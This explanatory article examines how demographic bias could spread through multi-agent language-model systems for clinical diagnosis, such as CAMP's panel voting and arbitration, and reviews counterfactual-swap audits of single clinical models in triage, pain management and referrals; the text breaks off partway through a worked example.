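# Demographic bias in multi-agent language-model systems for clinical prediction

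## How does a multi-agent clinical panel reach a prediction?

A multi-agent clinical prediction system combines the outputs of several agents into one prediction about a patient, such as a list of diagnoses. Each agent is a call to a language model with a role and a task, such as acting as a neurologist and reviewing some diagnoses, and other parts of the system use its output. The underlying model is called the backbone, and one backbone often plays every role. Developers build these teams because reading a case from the perspective of several specialties may catch errors that a single reading misses. Audits of single clinical models mostly find demographic bias, according to the overview in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), and a team built from such a model could reduce that bias, pass it on or increase it.

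Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026) warn in *One Panel Does Not Fit All* that demographic and socioeconomic biases in the underlying model "may propagate into panel assembly, voting, and arbitration", which are stages of their system, CAMP (Case-Adaptive Multi-agent Panel). They consider a formal bias audit outside the scope of their paper and recommend it for future study. How a bias could spread through these stages depends on what each agent reads and which agents' outputs count when agents disagree.

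### First judgement and panel assembly

CAMP takes a clinical note and a list of candidate diagnoses, some correct and the rest distractors, and accepts or rejects each candidate.

An attending-physician agent, named for the senior doctor responsible for a patient in a US hospital, first reads the note and the whole candidate list and marks each diagnosis ACCEPT or REJECT. Its prompt includes instructions to think step by step about the hospital course, select only diagnoses that the stay supports, and leave out any in which it has low confidence. CAMP stores these first judgements without passing them to the specialists, and uses them only when the panel lacks the expertise to decide.

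The attending agent then assembles the panel. A new prompt gives it the role of a chief physician coordinating a consultation. The agent summarises the main clinical issues in one or two sentences and recruits exactly three specialists, giving each a clinical role and a one-sentence focus directive on what evidence to prioritise. In one example from the paper, the attending agent tells a neurologist agent to focus on a right vertebral artery that did not show up on imaging and on the patient's wide-based gait. The specialists and directives vary by case, which is what "case-adaptive" means in the system's name. The chosen specialties broadly match the hospital services that treated the patients.

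### Votes and routing

The three specialists work separately. Each reads the same note and the full candidate list. For every diagnosis, each specialist returns a vote, a passage quoted from the note as evidence, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a short rationale. The vote is KEEP, REFUSE or NEUTRAL (the printed prompts use REMOVE instead of REFUSE). Lu and colleagues added NEUTRAL to let specialists abstain, because a forced yes or no introduces noise when a diagnosis is outside a specialist's field, as when an addiction specialist has to judge a narrowed carotid artery.

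The routing step then applies a fixed vote-counting rule to each diagnosis separately. Let K, R and N be the numbers of KEEP, REFUSE and NEUTRAL votes for a diagnosis.

- Strong consensus: CAMP accepts the diagnosis if R = 0 and K > N, and rejects it if K = 0 and R > N.
- Weak consensus: if K × R = 0 and the larger of K and R is no greater than N, the attending agent's first judgement stands.
- Conflict: if K > 0 and R > 0, the diagnosis goes to arbitration.

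Three specialists can produce only ten different tallies, so the whole rule fits in a small table.

| KEEP–REFUSE–NEUTRAL | Route | What settles the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0–0, 2–0–1 | Strong consensus | The specialists' votes: accept |
| 0–3–0, 0–2–1 | Strong consensus | The specialists' votes: reject |
| 1–0–2, 0–1–2, 0–0–3 | Weak consensus | The attending agent's first judgement |
| 2–1–0, 1–2–0, 1–1–1 | Conflict | The attending agent's arbitration |

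The attending agent therefore makes the final decision in six of the ten tallies. Lu and colleagues do not report how often each tally occurs.

Changing one vote is often enough to change the route. If two specialists vote KEEP and one abstains, CAMP accepts the diagnosis. If one of the KEEP votes becomes NEUTRAL, CAMP uses the first judgement instead, and if the abstention becomes REFUSE, the diagnosis goes to arbitration. A demographic cue that changes a single specialist's vote can therefore change which agent decides, even where it would not have changed the majority. The router also does not use the confidence scores, so a low-confidence REFUSE triggers arbitration just as a high-confidence one does.

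In arbitration, the attending agent rereads the note and reviews each contested diagnosis with every specialist's vote, quote, confidence and rationale. The prompt instructs it to check the quotes against the note and disregard claims it cannot verify. It then weighs the arguments to decide whether to include each diagnosis, and need not follow the majority. The accepted diagnoses form the committed decision, which is the final output of the whole system. CAMP can also write a summary of the hospital stay organised around these diagnoses, so an error in the committed decision can carry over into the text a clinician would read.

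### The mastitis case

Lu and colleagues illustrate arbitration with a patient for whom one candidate diagnosis was mastitis, an inflammation of the breast. Two specialists voted REFUSE because the patient had no systemic signs of inflammation and imaging showed no abscess or mass. The infectious disease specialist voted KEEP, arguing that local redness and swelling were sufficient for early mastitis.

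The tally was 1–2–0, and because K and R were both above zero, the diagnosis went to arbitration. A majority vote would have rejected it, but the attending agent sided with the minority. It reasoned that redness and swelling were definite positive findings, and that the absence of fever and abscess did not count against an early case because both are late complications. The override was correct, since the hospital's discharge diagnosis was mastitis.

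None of the agents disputed the redness or the absence of an abscess, but they differed on how much weight to give each finding. CAMP has no rule for this, so the attending agent decides case by case. That discretion saved a correct diagnosis here, but it would also allow the agent to apply a different standard of evidence to a different kind of patient. The paper presents the case as a representative example and doesn't report how often arbitration overturns a majority or how often it is right to do so.

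In another published case, the attending agent sided with the majority. A 65-year-old man with a history of alcohol abuse arrived unsteady on his feet after drinking vodka during the night. A neurologist agent and an addiction specialist agent voted to keep the diagnosis "gait difficulty, likely related to alcohol use", with confidence scores of 0.7 and 0.9. A vascular surgeon agent, with a score of 0.6, attributed the problem to a blocked artery. The attending agent accepted the alcohol-related diagnosis, citing the timing of the drinking and describing the surgeon's argument as speculative and lower in confidence. It therefore took into account the confidence scores, which the router ignores.

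### Teams whose agents read one another

CAMP's specialists never see each other's answers, but in many other multi-agent medical systems, the agents respond to each other's work. In *MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023), expert agents write separate analyses, and another agent merges them into a report. Every expert then votes yes or no on the report, and those who vote no propose changes. An agent revises the report and the experts vote again, until all of them approve or five rounds have passed. Another agent then answers the medical question from the final report.

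In *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024), a moderator agent first rates the case as low, moderate or high in complexity, and a recruiter agent builds a team to match. A low-complexity case gets a single agent. A moderate one gets a group of specialists who exchange messages over several rounds, with feedback from the moderator when they disagree. A high-complexity case gets a series of teams that write reports, each building on the earlier ones. Because the complexity rating determines whether a patient gets a panel at all, it could introduce bias at a step that CAMP doesn't have.

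In the original MedAgents design, Tang and colleagues fixed the number of experts (usually five for the question and two for the answer options) but had the model choose their fields for each question. Lu and colleagues, who criticise earlier multi-agent systems for using fixed roles, therefore go too far in describing MedAgents as a team with fixed specialties. Kim and colleagues also recruit agents for each case. CAMP differs more clearly from these systems in that only the arbitrator reads the specialists' reasoning, whereas agents in MedAgents and in the group discussions of MDAgents can change their positions after reading what their peers wrote.

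All of these designs come from benchmark research. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of the field, describes a simulated panel of physicians that outperformed human generalists, but cautions that this result comes from a controlled benchmark setting. CAMP's developers call their system a research prototype that has not been validated for autonomous clinical decisions.

### What the agents can see about the patient

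CAMP's cases come from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified set of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that much of the research on clinical language models relies on. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the database as covering adults who came to the hospital's emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019. Version 2.2 holds about 431,000 hospital stays by about 181,000 patients, and its fields include administrative gender, age and type of insurance. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes the companion set of free-text notes, which has 331,794 discharge summaries. Three underscores mark each place where software removed an identifier, such as a name.

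De-identification does not hide the patient's demographic group. CAMP's cases come from a subset of 270,033 notes that Aali, Van Veen and colleagues (2025) prepared in *MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC*. They kept only notes with a section headed "Sex", to make later subgroup analyses easier. When Lu and colleagues prepared these notes for CAMP, they cut the sections that give the diagnosis away, such as the discharge diagnosis and discharge medications, and used a language model to blank out revealing phrases elsewhere, but they left the demographics in.

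Race can appear in the narrative text too. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) had to remove explicit racial terms from the same hospital's nursing notes before its analysis, and the notes still differed detectably by race. Insurance, language and the wording of a note can all be proxies, meaning that a model can infer a patient's group from them without an explicit label.

Every agent in CAMP reads the full note. It is included in the prompts for the first judgement, the panel assembly, the specialist reviews and the arbitration, so the patient's sex and anything else that can be inferred from the text are available at every stage. The attending role reads the note three times, and a bias would act differently each time.

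- At the first judgement, a bias reaches the committed decision only through weak consensus, that is, when most of the specialists abstain.
- At panel assembly, it changes who votes and what they look for. This affects every candidate diagnosis of that patient at once, including those on which the specialists later agree.
- At arbitration, it affects contested diagnoses only. The attending agent there has the patient's demographics in front of it along with rationales from specialists who saw the same demographics.

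In each of CAMP's test runs, a single language model filled the roles of the attending physician and all three specialists. The same model, given another prompt, also served as the arbitrator that checks the specialists.

### How CAMP performed

Lu and colleagues tested diagnosis prediction on 2,000 cases randomly sampled from patients with at most three final diagnoses. Each case came with a list of 6 candidate diagnoses if the patient had one correct diagnosis, 8 if there were two, and 12 if there were three. The incorrect candidates came from other patients' diagnoses, after a language model had filtered out synonyms of the correct ones. The task is therefore easier than open-ended diagnosis, because the short list always contains the correct answer.

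The main score is Macro F1, the average of F1 over the candidate diagnoses. For each diagnosis, F1 combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the system accepts) into one number. The methods compared include a single agent; chain-of-thought prompting, which asks one agent to reason step by step; majority voting among agents with identical prompts; and Devil's Advocate, in which a critic agent argues against a first proposal.

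| Backbone | Single agent | Best other baseline | CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.68 | 85.84 (majority voting) | 87.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.78 | 76.54 (chain-of-thought) | 82.20 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.12 | 85.56 (Devil's Advocate) | 85.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.95 | not tested | 91.31 |

CAMP beat the single agent on every backbone, but the margin varied widely. On Llama-3.1-70B it gained almost nine points, though plain majority voting alone gained about seven. On GPT-OSS-20B majority voting did worse than a single agent (74.00), and CAMP beat every other method by a large margin. On Gemma-3-27B CAMP came third, behind Devil's Advocate and a MedAgents-style team (85.34), although the paper's text ranks it in the top two on all four backbones. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, left little room for improvement, and CAMP gained only 1.36 points.

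The choice of three specialists is based on a smaller test of 200 cases with Llama-3.1-70B. In that test, macro F1 rose from 64.84 with one specialist to 68.97 with three, then stayed between 67 and 69 for panels of up to seven. These scores are far below the 87.50 reached with the same model in the main test, and the paper does not explain the difference.

None of these results is broken down by patient group, and an average can rise while the results for some patients get worse. On GPT-5.4, the share of cases in which the system picked exactly the right set of diagnoses rose from 74.65% to 75.65%, a net gain of 20 cases in 2,000. That gain could be 20 improvements spread evenly over all patients, or 60 improvements among men and 40 losses among women. Every note in the source data has a section for sex, so a breakdown by sex would have needed no new data.

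### Two meanings of bias

Such a breakdown would measure a group performance gap, the difference in the system's accuracy or error rates between groups of real patients, judged against recorded outcomes. If CAMP missed 10% of correct diagnoses in men and 15% in women, the gap would be five percentage points.

An allocation gap is something else. It is the average difference in the care that a system assigns to two demographic versions of the same cases. To measure it, researchers use a counterfactual swap: they run a case twice and change only the patient's demographic description. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, built versions of emergency cases that were identical to the byte apart from one descriptor, such as "Black" or "White". Any systematic difference between the outputs must then come from the descriptor. For *n* cases, with *a* as the care assigned, the gap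 is

allocation gap = (1/*n*) × Σ [*a*(Black version) − *a*(White version)].

In emergency medicine, *a* is often a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a triage scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Triage nurses assign the level by asking whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention, whether the presentation is high-risk, how many resources the patient will need and whether the vital signs are dangerous. About 94% of US emergency departments use the scale, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). Because lower numbers mean greater urgency, a negative gap in the formula means that the Black versions received more urgent triage.

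A related measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes under the swap. It includes changes in opposite directions, which cancel out in the allocation gap because the gap is an average. If a system moves ten patients up one level and ten others down one level, its allocation gap is zero but its flip rate is not. In CAMP, a flip would be a diagnosis that the system accepts for one version of a patient and rejects for the other.

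A system can be equally accurate for two groups of patients and still treat them differently. If a patient's recorded ESI level is 3, and a system assigns level 2 to the Black version and level 4 to the White version, both answers are wrong by one level, but the Black version would be seen well before the White version. Wang and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in five models. The average error against the recorded triage levels differed between the Black and White versions by no more than 0.034 of a level in any model, but the Black versions tended to receive more urgent triage.

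A system may also give the same answer under every demographic swap and still make more errors for one group, for instance because that group's notes contain less detail. The swap changes the label but not the proxies in the note.

Both measures have a weakness in medicine. The swap's weakness is that demographics are sometimes legitimate evidence. Mastitis is far more common in women, so a system that judged it equally likely in a man with the same note would be wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore limited their test of sex bias to 118 encounters in which the patient's sex should make no clinical difference.

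The group performance gap depends on the recorded outcomes, which are themselves human judgements. The Emergency Nurses Association reports that, in studies of ESI in use, staff assigned the right level only 59% of the time. The association has added material to its handbook on how racism and other forms of bias lead to inaccurate triage, and it acknowledges that some practice cases in the previous edition reinforced such bias. CAMP's answer key is the set of diagnoses that the hospital's clinicians recorded at discharge. If they overlooked a condition more often in one group, a model that overlooked it in the same patients would be scored as correct.

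## What have audits of single clinical models found, and what did they leave out?

Most of the evidence on demographic bias in clinical language models comes from counterfactual swaps, which change the patient's demographic descriptor, applied to one model at a time. The descriptor may be a label, such as "Black woman", or only a name common in one group. The model answers a question about each version, such as which ESI level to assign, with one call per version. If the question has a correct answer, the audit can report the difference in accuracy between versions as well as a flip rate or an allocation gap.

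*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reviews several earlier tests, which used much older models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different treatment by race and sex on Q-Pain, a set of pain-management cases. Omiye and colleagues found that four commercial models from 2023 repeated debunked claims about racial differences, and Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote stereotyped patient descriptions. These results are evidence that a model can pick up such biases from its training text, but they provide little evidence about current models.

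### Emergency care and mental-health referrals

One of the largest audits, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Half of the cases were real and half were synthetic (Young and Matthews, *EQUITRIAGE*, 2026). The recommendations covered triage priority, diagnostic tests, treatment and mental-health evaluation.

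UCSF's summary *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health evaluation more often for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, even where the case did not call for them. The largest reported effect was for some LGBTQIA+ groups, for whom the models recommended mental-health assessments about six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated, a figure cited in Tzortzatou Nanopoulou's *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026). Income mattered most for testing. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients.

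The six-to-seven-fold figure compares recommendations for LGBTQIA+ patients with clinical need, not with recommendations for other patients who had the same symptoms. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*. Three of the team, including Omar, also worked on the *Nature Medicine* audit. They had a language model write 100 clinic cases, which two senior gastroenterologists reviewed. Ten models then answered four questions about each case, once with no demographic label and once with each of 33 labels, for a total of 136,000 answers.

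The labels affected mental-health referrals most. Compared with the unlabelled version, the odds of a referral were 1.50 times as high for a Black transgender woman, 1.63 times for a Black unhoused patient and 1.49 times for a low-income patient. If a model referred 20% of unlabelled patients, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean it referred about 27% of labelled ones, which is a substantial increase for patients who came about a bowel complaint but much smaller than a sixfold one.

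*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to 100 invented emergency cases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* also uses a similar design to test three Chinese models, which produced 45,600 differential diagnoses and treatment plans from published teaching cases. Across this task and two others, biases by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance were more frequent than biases by education.

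Omar and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt. This worked in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF.

### Exam questions with a known answer

Answers to exam questions are easier to mark as right or wrong than recommendations for a scan, because exams have answer keys. In *AMQA*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a bias test, later renamed FairMedQA, from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions and removed those in which the patient's demographics could affect the correct answer, which left 801. They then stripped the demographics from each question and wrote six versions of it: White and Black, male and female, high-income and low-income. This produced 4,806 items (801 × 6). Xiao and colleagues describe these as question pairs, but they are single versions, which form 2,403 matched pairs.

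The versions of a question differ by more than a word. One language model wrote a description of the patient's background meant to provoke bias, and another worked it into the question. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, then answered the question. If it gave the same answer as it did to the neutral question, the description could be revised up to twice. Human reviewers checked all the versions, including those that never changed the answer.

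Of the first five models tested, GPT-4.1 had the smallest gap, at just over 10 percentage points in favour of the privileged versions, and the worst had a gap of more than 28. A later round with twelve models found gaps of 3 to 19 points, according to the review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

Xiao and colleagues compared their results with those from an earlier dataset by Benkirane and colleagues to see how much of this gap comes from the way the test was built. The earlier dataset changes only the demographic attribute. The two datasets contain different questions, but the models are the same.

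| Model and comparison | Gap with a simple swap | Gap with a provocative description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, White and Black | 4.23 points | 18.73 points |
| GPT-4o, male and female | 1.50 points | 14.11 points |
| GPT-4-turbo, White and Black | 1.07 points | 20.10 points |
| GPT-4-turbo, male and female | 0.50 points | 16.85 points |

The larger gaps therefore measure how far text chosen to sway a model can shift its answers. They are a poor guide to how often an ordinary clinical note would have the same effect. The smaller gaps may understate the effect of ordinary notes, which often include a paragraph on where the patient lives and works.

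### Sex swaps in triage

Young and Matthews tested whether a patient's sex changes the ESI level that a model assigns. Their cases come from emergency visits to the Boston hospital that also supplied CAMP's notes. Each vignette gives the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, history and medications from the record, plus an invented first name. They made a copy of each vignette with the opposite sex and a matching name, then ran the resulting 9,346 pairs through five models.

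Besides the flip rate, they report a female-to-male ratio to show the direction of the flips. It is the number of flips in which the female version got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the male version did. A ratio of 1 means the flips were evenly split. They also ran a "blind" condition, which removes the name, age and sex.

| Model | Flip rate | Female-to-male ratio | Flip rate, blind | Ratio, blind |
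|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | 0.99 |

Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, but most of its flips are probably run-to-run variation rather than demographic bias. Blinding should make the text of a case's two versions identical, yet Nemotron still changed its answer in 63.5% of blinded pairs. Run-to-run variation may also explain most of the flips by Mistral and DeepSeek. Young and Matthews measured repeat variation only for Gemini, where it was 0.4%.

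The ratio is better evidence here, because random variation should affect both sexes equally. DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15 implies that, of about 1,120 flips, 765 went against the female version and 355 against the male. This imbalance disappeared when the patient's sex and age were hidden from the model. For chest pain, DeepSeek's split was 91 to 10. Gemini showed the same tendency more weakly overall, but its ratio for chest pain was 4.83.

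Young and Matthews describe their effects as much larger than the 2.1% that Guerra-Adames and colleagues found in French emergency admissions, but this compares a ratio of flips with a share of patients. As a net share of all pairs, the excess against women is about 4.4% for DeepSeek and 1.7% for Gemini, which is much closer to the French result.

The other two prompts worked less well than blinding. An instruction to ignore demographics lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 without reducing accuracy, but barely changed DeepSeek's (2.12). It also raised the flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced agreement with the recorded triage levels for all five models and raised the flip rate for four. The exception was Gemini, which put 93% of patients in the most urgent level and so had little room to flip.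 CAMP's attending agent also has to think step by step, but it judges diagnoses rather than urgency, so these results may not apply to it.

Blinding can also remove useful information. Age is relevant to triage, and removing it along with sex lowered every model's agreement with the recorded levels, slightly for Gemini and substantially for Nemotron. The drop could be larger in diagnosis, where sex is often evidence.

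DeepSeek would have passed a different fairness check, which compares later hospital admission rates for women and men whom the model assigned the same ESI level. These rates differed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. If the calculation included the sex-swapped copies, which have the same outcomes as their originals, that would partly explain the small difference. Either way, the check did not detect the model's tendency to rate the female version of a patient as less urgent.

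### Audits that found little or no effect

Young and Matthews later ran the pain-management audit, in November 2026. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. They used 50 clinician-written cases from Q-Pain and six that they drafted with a language model. Each case was presented with male and female patients of four races, identified either by a label or only by a name, though the Q-Pain cases kept gendered pronouns. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and made a decision about opioid treatment, and the researchers compared each answer with the one for a White man.

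None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. For pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 comparisons ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point. The opioid results were less precise. Most ruled out a difference of ten percentage points, but 9 of the 238 comparisons on whether to offer an opioid did not.

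A less strict correction, applied within each configuration, left six differences. All six favoured Black patients, who were given slightly higher pain ratings or offered opioids more often than the White man. The largest was in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, which offered opioids to Black men about ten percentage points more often.

Responses differed far more between models than between patients. On the same Q-Pain cases, one model chose the high opioid dose for the White man in 6% of responses and another did so in 93%. Even two copies of Gemma 3 12B, one run locally at reduced numerical precision and the other through a commercial service, differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they chose the high dose. A hospital therefore can't assume that an audit of a model applies to its own installation.

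The study also found ways an audit can mislead. In a pilot, the cases stated the patient's own pain score, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses. Those responses could not reveal bias because the models were not judging the pain themselves. Later, one model seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than the White man's. The difference came mostly from one of the two names used for White men, Greg Baker, and largely vanished with the other, Todd Walsh. If the study had used only Greg Baker, the difference would have looked like an effect of race.

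*Large language model bias auditing for periodontal diagnosis using an ambiguity-probe methodology* (Nantakeeratipat, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 15 invented cases of gum disease. Each case was combined with 42 patient profiles that varied in ethnicity, age, gender, income and access to care, and each model judged all 630 combinations. Five of the cases were deliberately ambiguous, on the theory that a model might rely on stereotypes when the clinical evidence is inconclusive. On the clear cases, GPT-4o was 70.5% accurate and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 33.3% accurate, but neither model showed a significant demographic effect, even on the ambiguous cases.

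This is weaker evidence of fairness than the pain ratings. Nantakeeratipat concludes that both models are demographically neutral but did not test for equivalence, and a pilot with five ambiguous cases could miss a modest effect. In one clear case, Gemini tended to overstate the disease in patients with poor access to care and understate it in those with good access. This pattern may be chance or a bias that the study was too small to confirm.

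*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, with names as the only demographic cue. In triage, two models decided whether to escalate a patient and how urgent the case was. None of the ten combinations of model and prompt showed a significant group effect, though each was tested on only twelve invented patients. In hiring, four combinations showed a significant effect, with names associated with White men scoring lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

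In one AgentFairBench prompt, titled "simulated panel", a single model plays both an advocate and a sceptical reviewer within one call. The prompt therefore does not test a team like CAMP, and Morla and colleagues acknowledge that no agents exchange messages.

### Which groups receive more care?

Studies of human clinicians mostly point to under-treatment. In the studies that Young and Matthews review, Black patients in US emergency departments received less urgent triage levels than White patients with matched cases, and women with acute heart problems waited longer for evaluation than men. In one emergency department study cited in the pain-management audit, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men with similar pain scores.

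Several model audits found racial differences in the opposite direction. Omar and colleagues found that models recommended more urgent care for patients labelled as Black, and the few differences that remained in the pain-management audit favoured Black patients. The triage study by Wang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction.

One possible reason is that developers train models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race. Young and Matthews suggest this in the pain-management audit but do not test it. It would fit their finding that the shift was weaker when only a name indicated the patient's race. For other labels, such as homelessness, some extra caution may be clinically justified because homelessness brings health risks.

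More care can leave a patient worse off. An unnecessary invasive procedure can do harm, and a mental-health referral for a physical complaint can delay the right diagnosis. Human clinicians have a record of attributing women's pain to psychological causes, and a model that sends transgender patients with bowel symptoms for a mental-health assessment may be making a similar mistake.

The results for sex differed from those for race. DeepSeek and Gemini gave women less urgent triage than men, as human clinicians have done, and the gap was largest for chest pain. But the models don't seem to copy the human bias exactly. In heart attack care, the disparity in deaths is greatest among younger women, whereas Gemini's female-to-male ratio rose with age, from 0.91 in patients under 45 to 2.13 in those aged 65 and over.

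A developer therefore cannot choose a correction from evidence about human clinicians alone. Telling a model to guard against the under-treatment of Black patients could widen the gap if the model already gives them more urgent care.

### Proxies in triage notes

Blinding removes the explicit label, but a model may still respond to proxies. According to Young and Matthews's summary, Zhang (2026) found that medication names and the phrasing of a complaint can trigger bias in emergency triage even after explicit identifiers are removed. Young and Matthews could not measure how common this is in their own audit, because both versions of each patient had the same medications and complaint. Any effect of those proxies would have cancelled out when the two versions were compared.

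Other researchers have changed the proxies directly. The pain-management audit cites a study in which a single sentence of stigmatising language shifted models towards less aggressive treatment, and the effect grew as the language got worse. It also cites Jarrett and colleagues, who compared triage decisions with patients' later outcomes. Psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use and frequent visits led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

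The results on race and insurance are hard to reconcile with those of Omar and colleagues and the Chinese audit, although the tasks and models differ. These results do suggest that an audit limited to race and sex labels could miss the most harmful cues. Some of those cues are also clinically relevant. A psychiatric history, for example, matters for many diagnoses, so a developer can't simply delete it.

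This is a particular concern for CAMP because its agents read a long discharge summary written by clinicians, while the EQUITRIAGE vignettes contain a few lines of structured data. A discharge summary can contain far more stigmatising phrases and social details, and every agent on the panel reads the same one.

### What the audits do not cover

Most audits compare final answers and ignore the reasoning. The reasoning matters more in a panel like CAMP's, because the arbitrator reads each specialist's rationale. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the explanations GPT-4.1 gave for 2,000 medical questions when only the patient's pronouns were changed. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity was about 0.85, but the lowest 5% of pairs fell below about 0.73.

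Ghosh and colleagues read a sample of pairs near that low end and found that GPT-4.1 sometimes treated a different symptom as decisive or left out a diagnostic step, even when the diagnosis stayed the same. A specialist agent could likewise cast the same vote but give a different argument for it. The researchers did not report how similar two explanations are when the pronouns stay the same, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation.

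Most audits also cover a narrow range of patients. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* points out that most studies of bias in clinical scenarios cover race and binary gender. Omar's and Levartovsky's teams, however, went well beyond these categories.

Few of the audits cover the strongest recent models. The pain-management audit included Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection AI released in October 2026, but most of its models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were small or older. Morla and colleagues tested Anthropic's Fable but reported only hiring results. Only one of CAMP's four backbones, GPT-OSS-20B, appears in any of the audits in the table below. It was tested on only the six drafted pain cases, too few for any difference to remain significant after correction.

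Each audit in the table tested a single model's answer to a fixed question. None involved a model choosing which specialists to consult, separate agents voting or an arbitrator settling a disagreement. The closest equivalent in CAMP to what they tested is the attending agent's first judgement, which becomes the committed decision only when most of the specialists abstain.

| Audit | What changed | Cases | Answer or action | Steps | Models |
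|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, as described by Mount Sinai | 32 backgrounds, including race, income, housing and sexuality | Half real, half invented | Answer: care recommendations | One | Nine, including GPT-4o |
| Xiao and colleagues | Race, sex and income, with a background description | Exam questions | Answer: multiple choice | One | First round: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max |
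| Young and Matthews | Sex and first name | Real records, invented names | Answer: ESI level | One | Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4.1-Nano, Mistral-Small-3.2, Nemotron-3-Super |
| Pain-management audit | Race and sex, by label or name | Invented | Answer: pain rating, opioid choice | One | 17, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam |
| Levartovsky and colleagues | 33 backgrounds, including gender identity, housing and income | Invented | Answer: four clinical questions | One call per question | Ten |
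| Nantakeeratipat | Ethnicity, age, gender, income, access to care | Invented | Answer: disease stage and grade | One | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Pronouns | Medical questions | Answer: explanation of the diagnosis | One | GPT-4.1 |
| Morla and colleagues, triage only | Race and sex, by name | Invented | Decision to escalate, not carried out | One, including the simulated panel | Claude Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B |

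## Can a patient's demographics change which specialists are consulted?

A patient's demographics could in principle change which specialists CAMP consults, because its attending agent reads the patient's full note, including sex, before it picks the panel. No published study appears to have tested this. The available evidence comes from related tasks, such as an X-ray agent's choice of software tools and models' decisions about whether to refer a patient.

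### Who joins the panel, and what they look for

Demographics could affect the attending agent's choice of specialists or the focus directives it gives them. A man and a woman with the same chest pain might get different specialists. Or both might get a cardiologist, but the directive might be to examine the heart tracing for one patient and to consider anxiety for the other. A difference in directives is harder to notice because both panels list the same specialties.

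Both also depend on the agent's opening summary of the case. A summary that begins with "anxious patient with chest tightness" can lead to a different panel of specialists than one that begins with "chest pain at rest".

CAMP counts all votes equally, but the recruiting agent in *TeamMedAgents* (2025) gives each team member a weight and also sets the size of the team. For one heart failure case, it gave a cardiologist a weight of 0.5, a clinical pharmacologist 0.3 and an internal medicine specialist 0.2. In such a system, a patient's demographics could reduce a specialist's influence without removing the specialist from the team.

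Recruiting specialists can raise or lower accuracy. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compares two kinds of team, both with a challenger agent, only one of which could add specialists. With GPT-4o-mini, adding specialists raised accuracy by eight percentage points on one set of medical questions and lowered it by six on another. The sets were small, so some of this may be chance. In a separate test, GPT-4.1-mini decided when to recruit. It added at least one specialist on 34 of 100 questions, but accuracy hardly changed (44% without recruitment and 43% with it).

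### A worked example

Suppose a patient has chest pain, and the candidate diagnoses include acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart that can mean a heart attack. For one version of the patient, the attending agent recruits a cardiologist, a pulmonologist and a gastroenterologist. The cardiologist and the pulmonologist vote KEEP, and the gastroenterologist abstains. For the other version, the attending agent recruits a psychiatrist instead of the cardiologist, and the psychiatrist abstains too.

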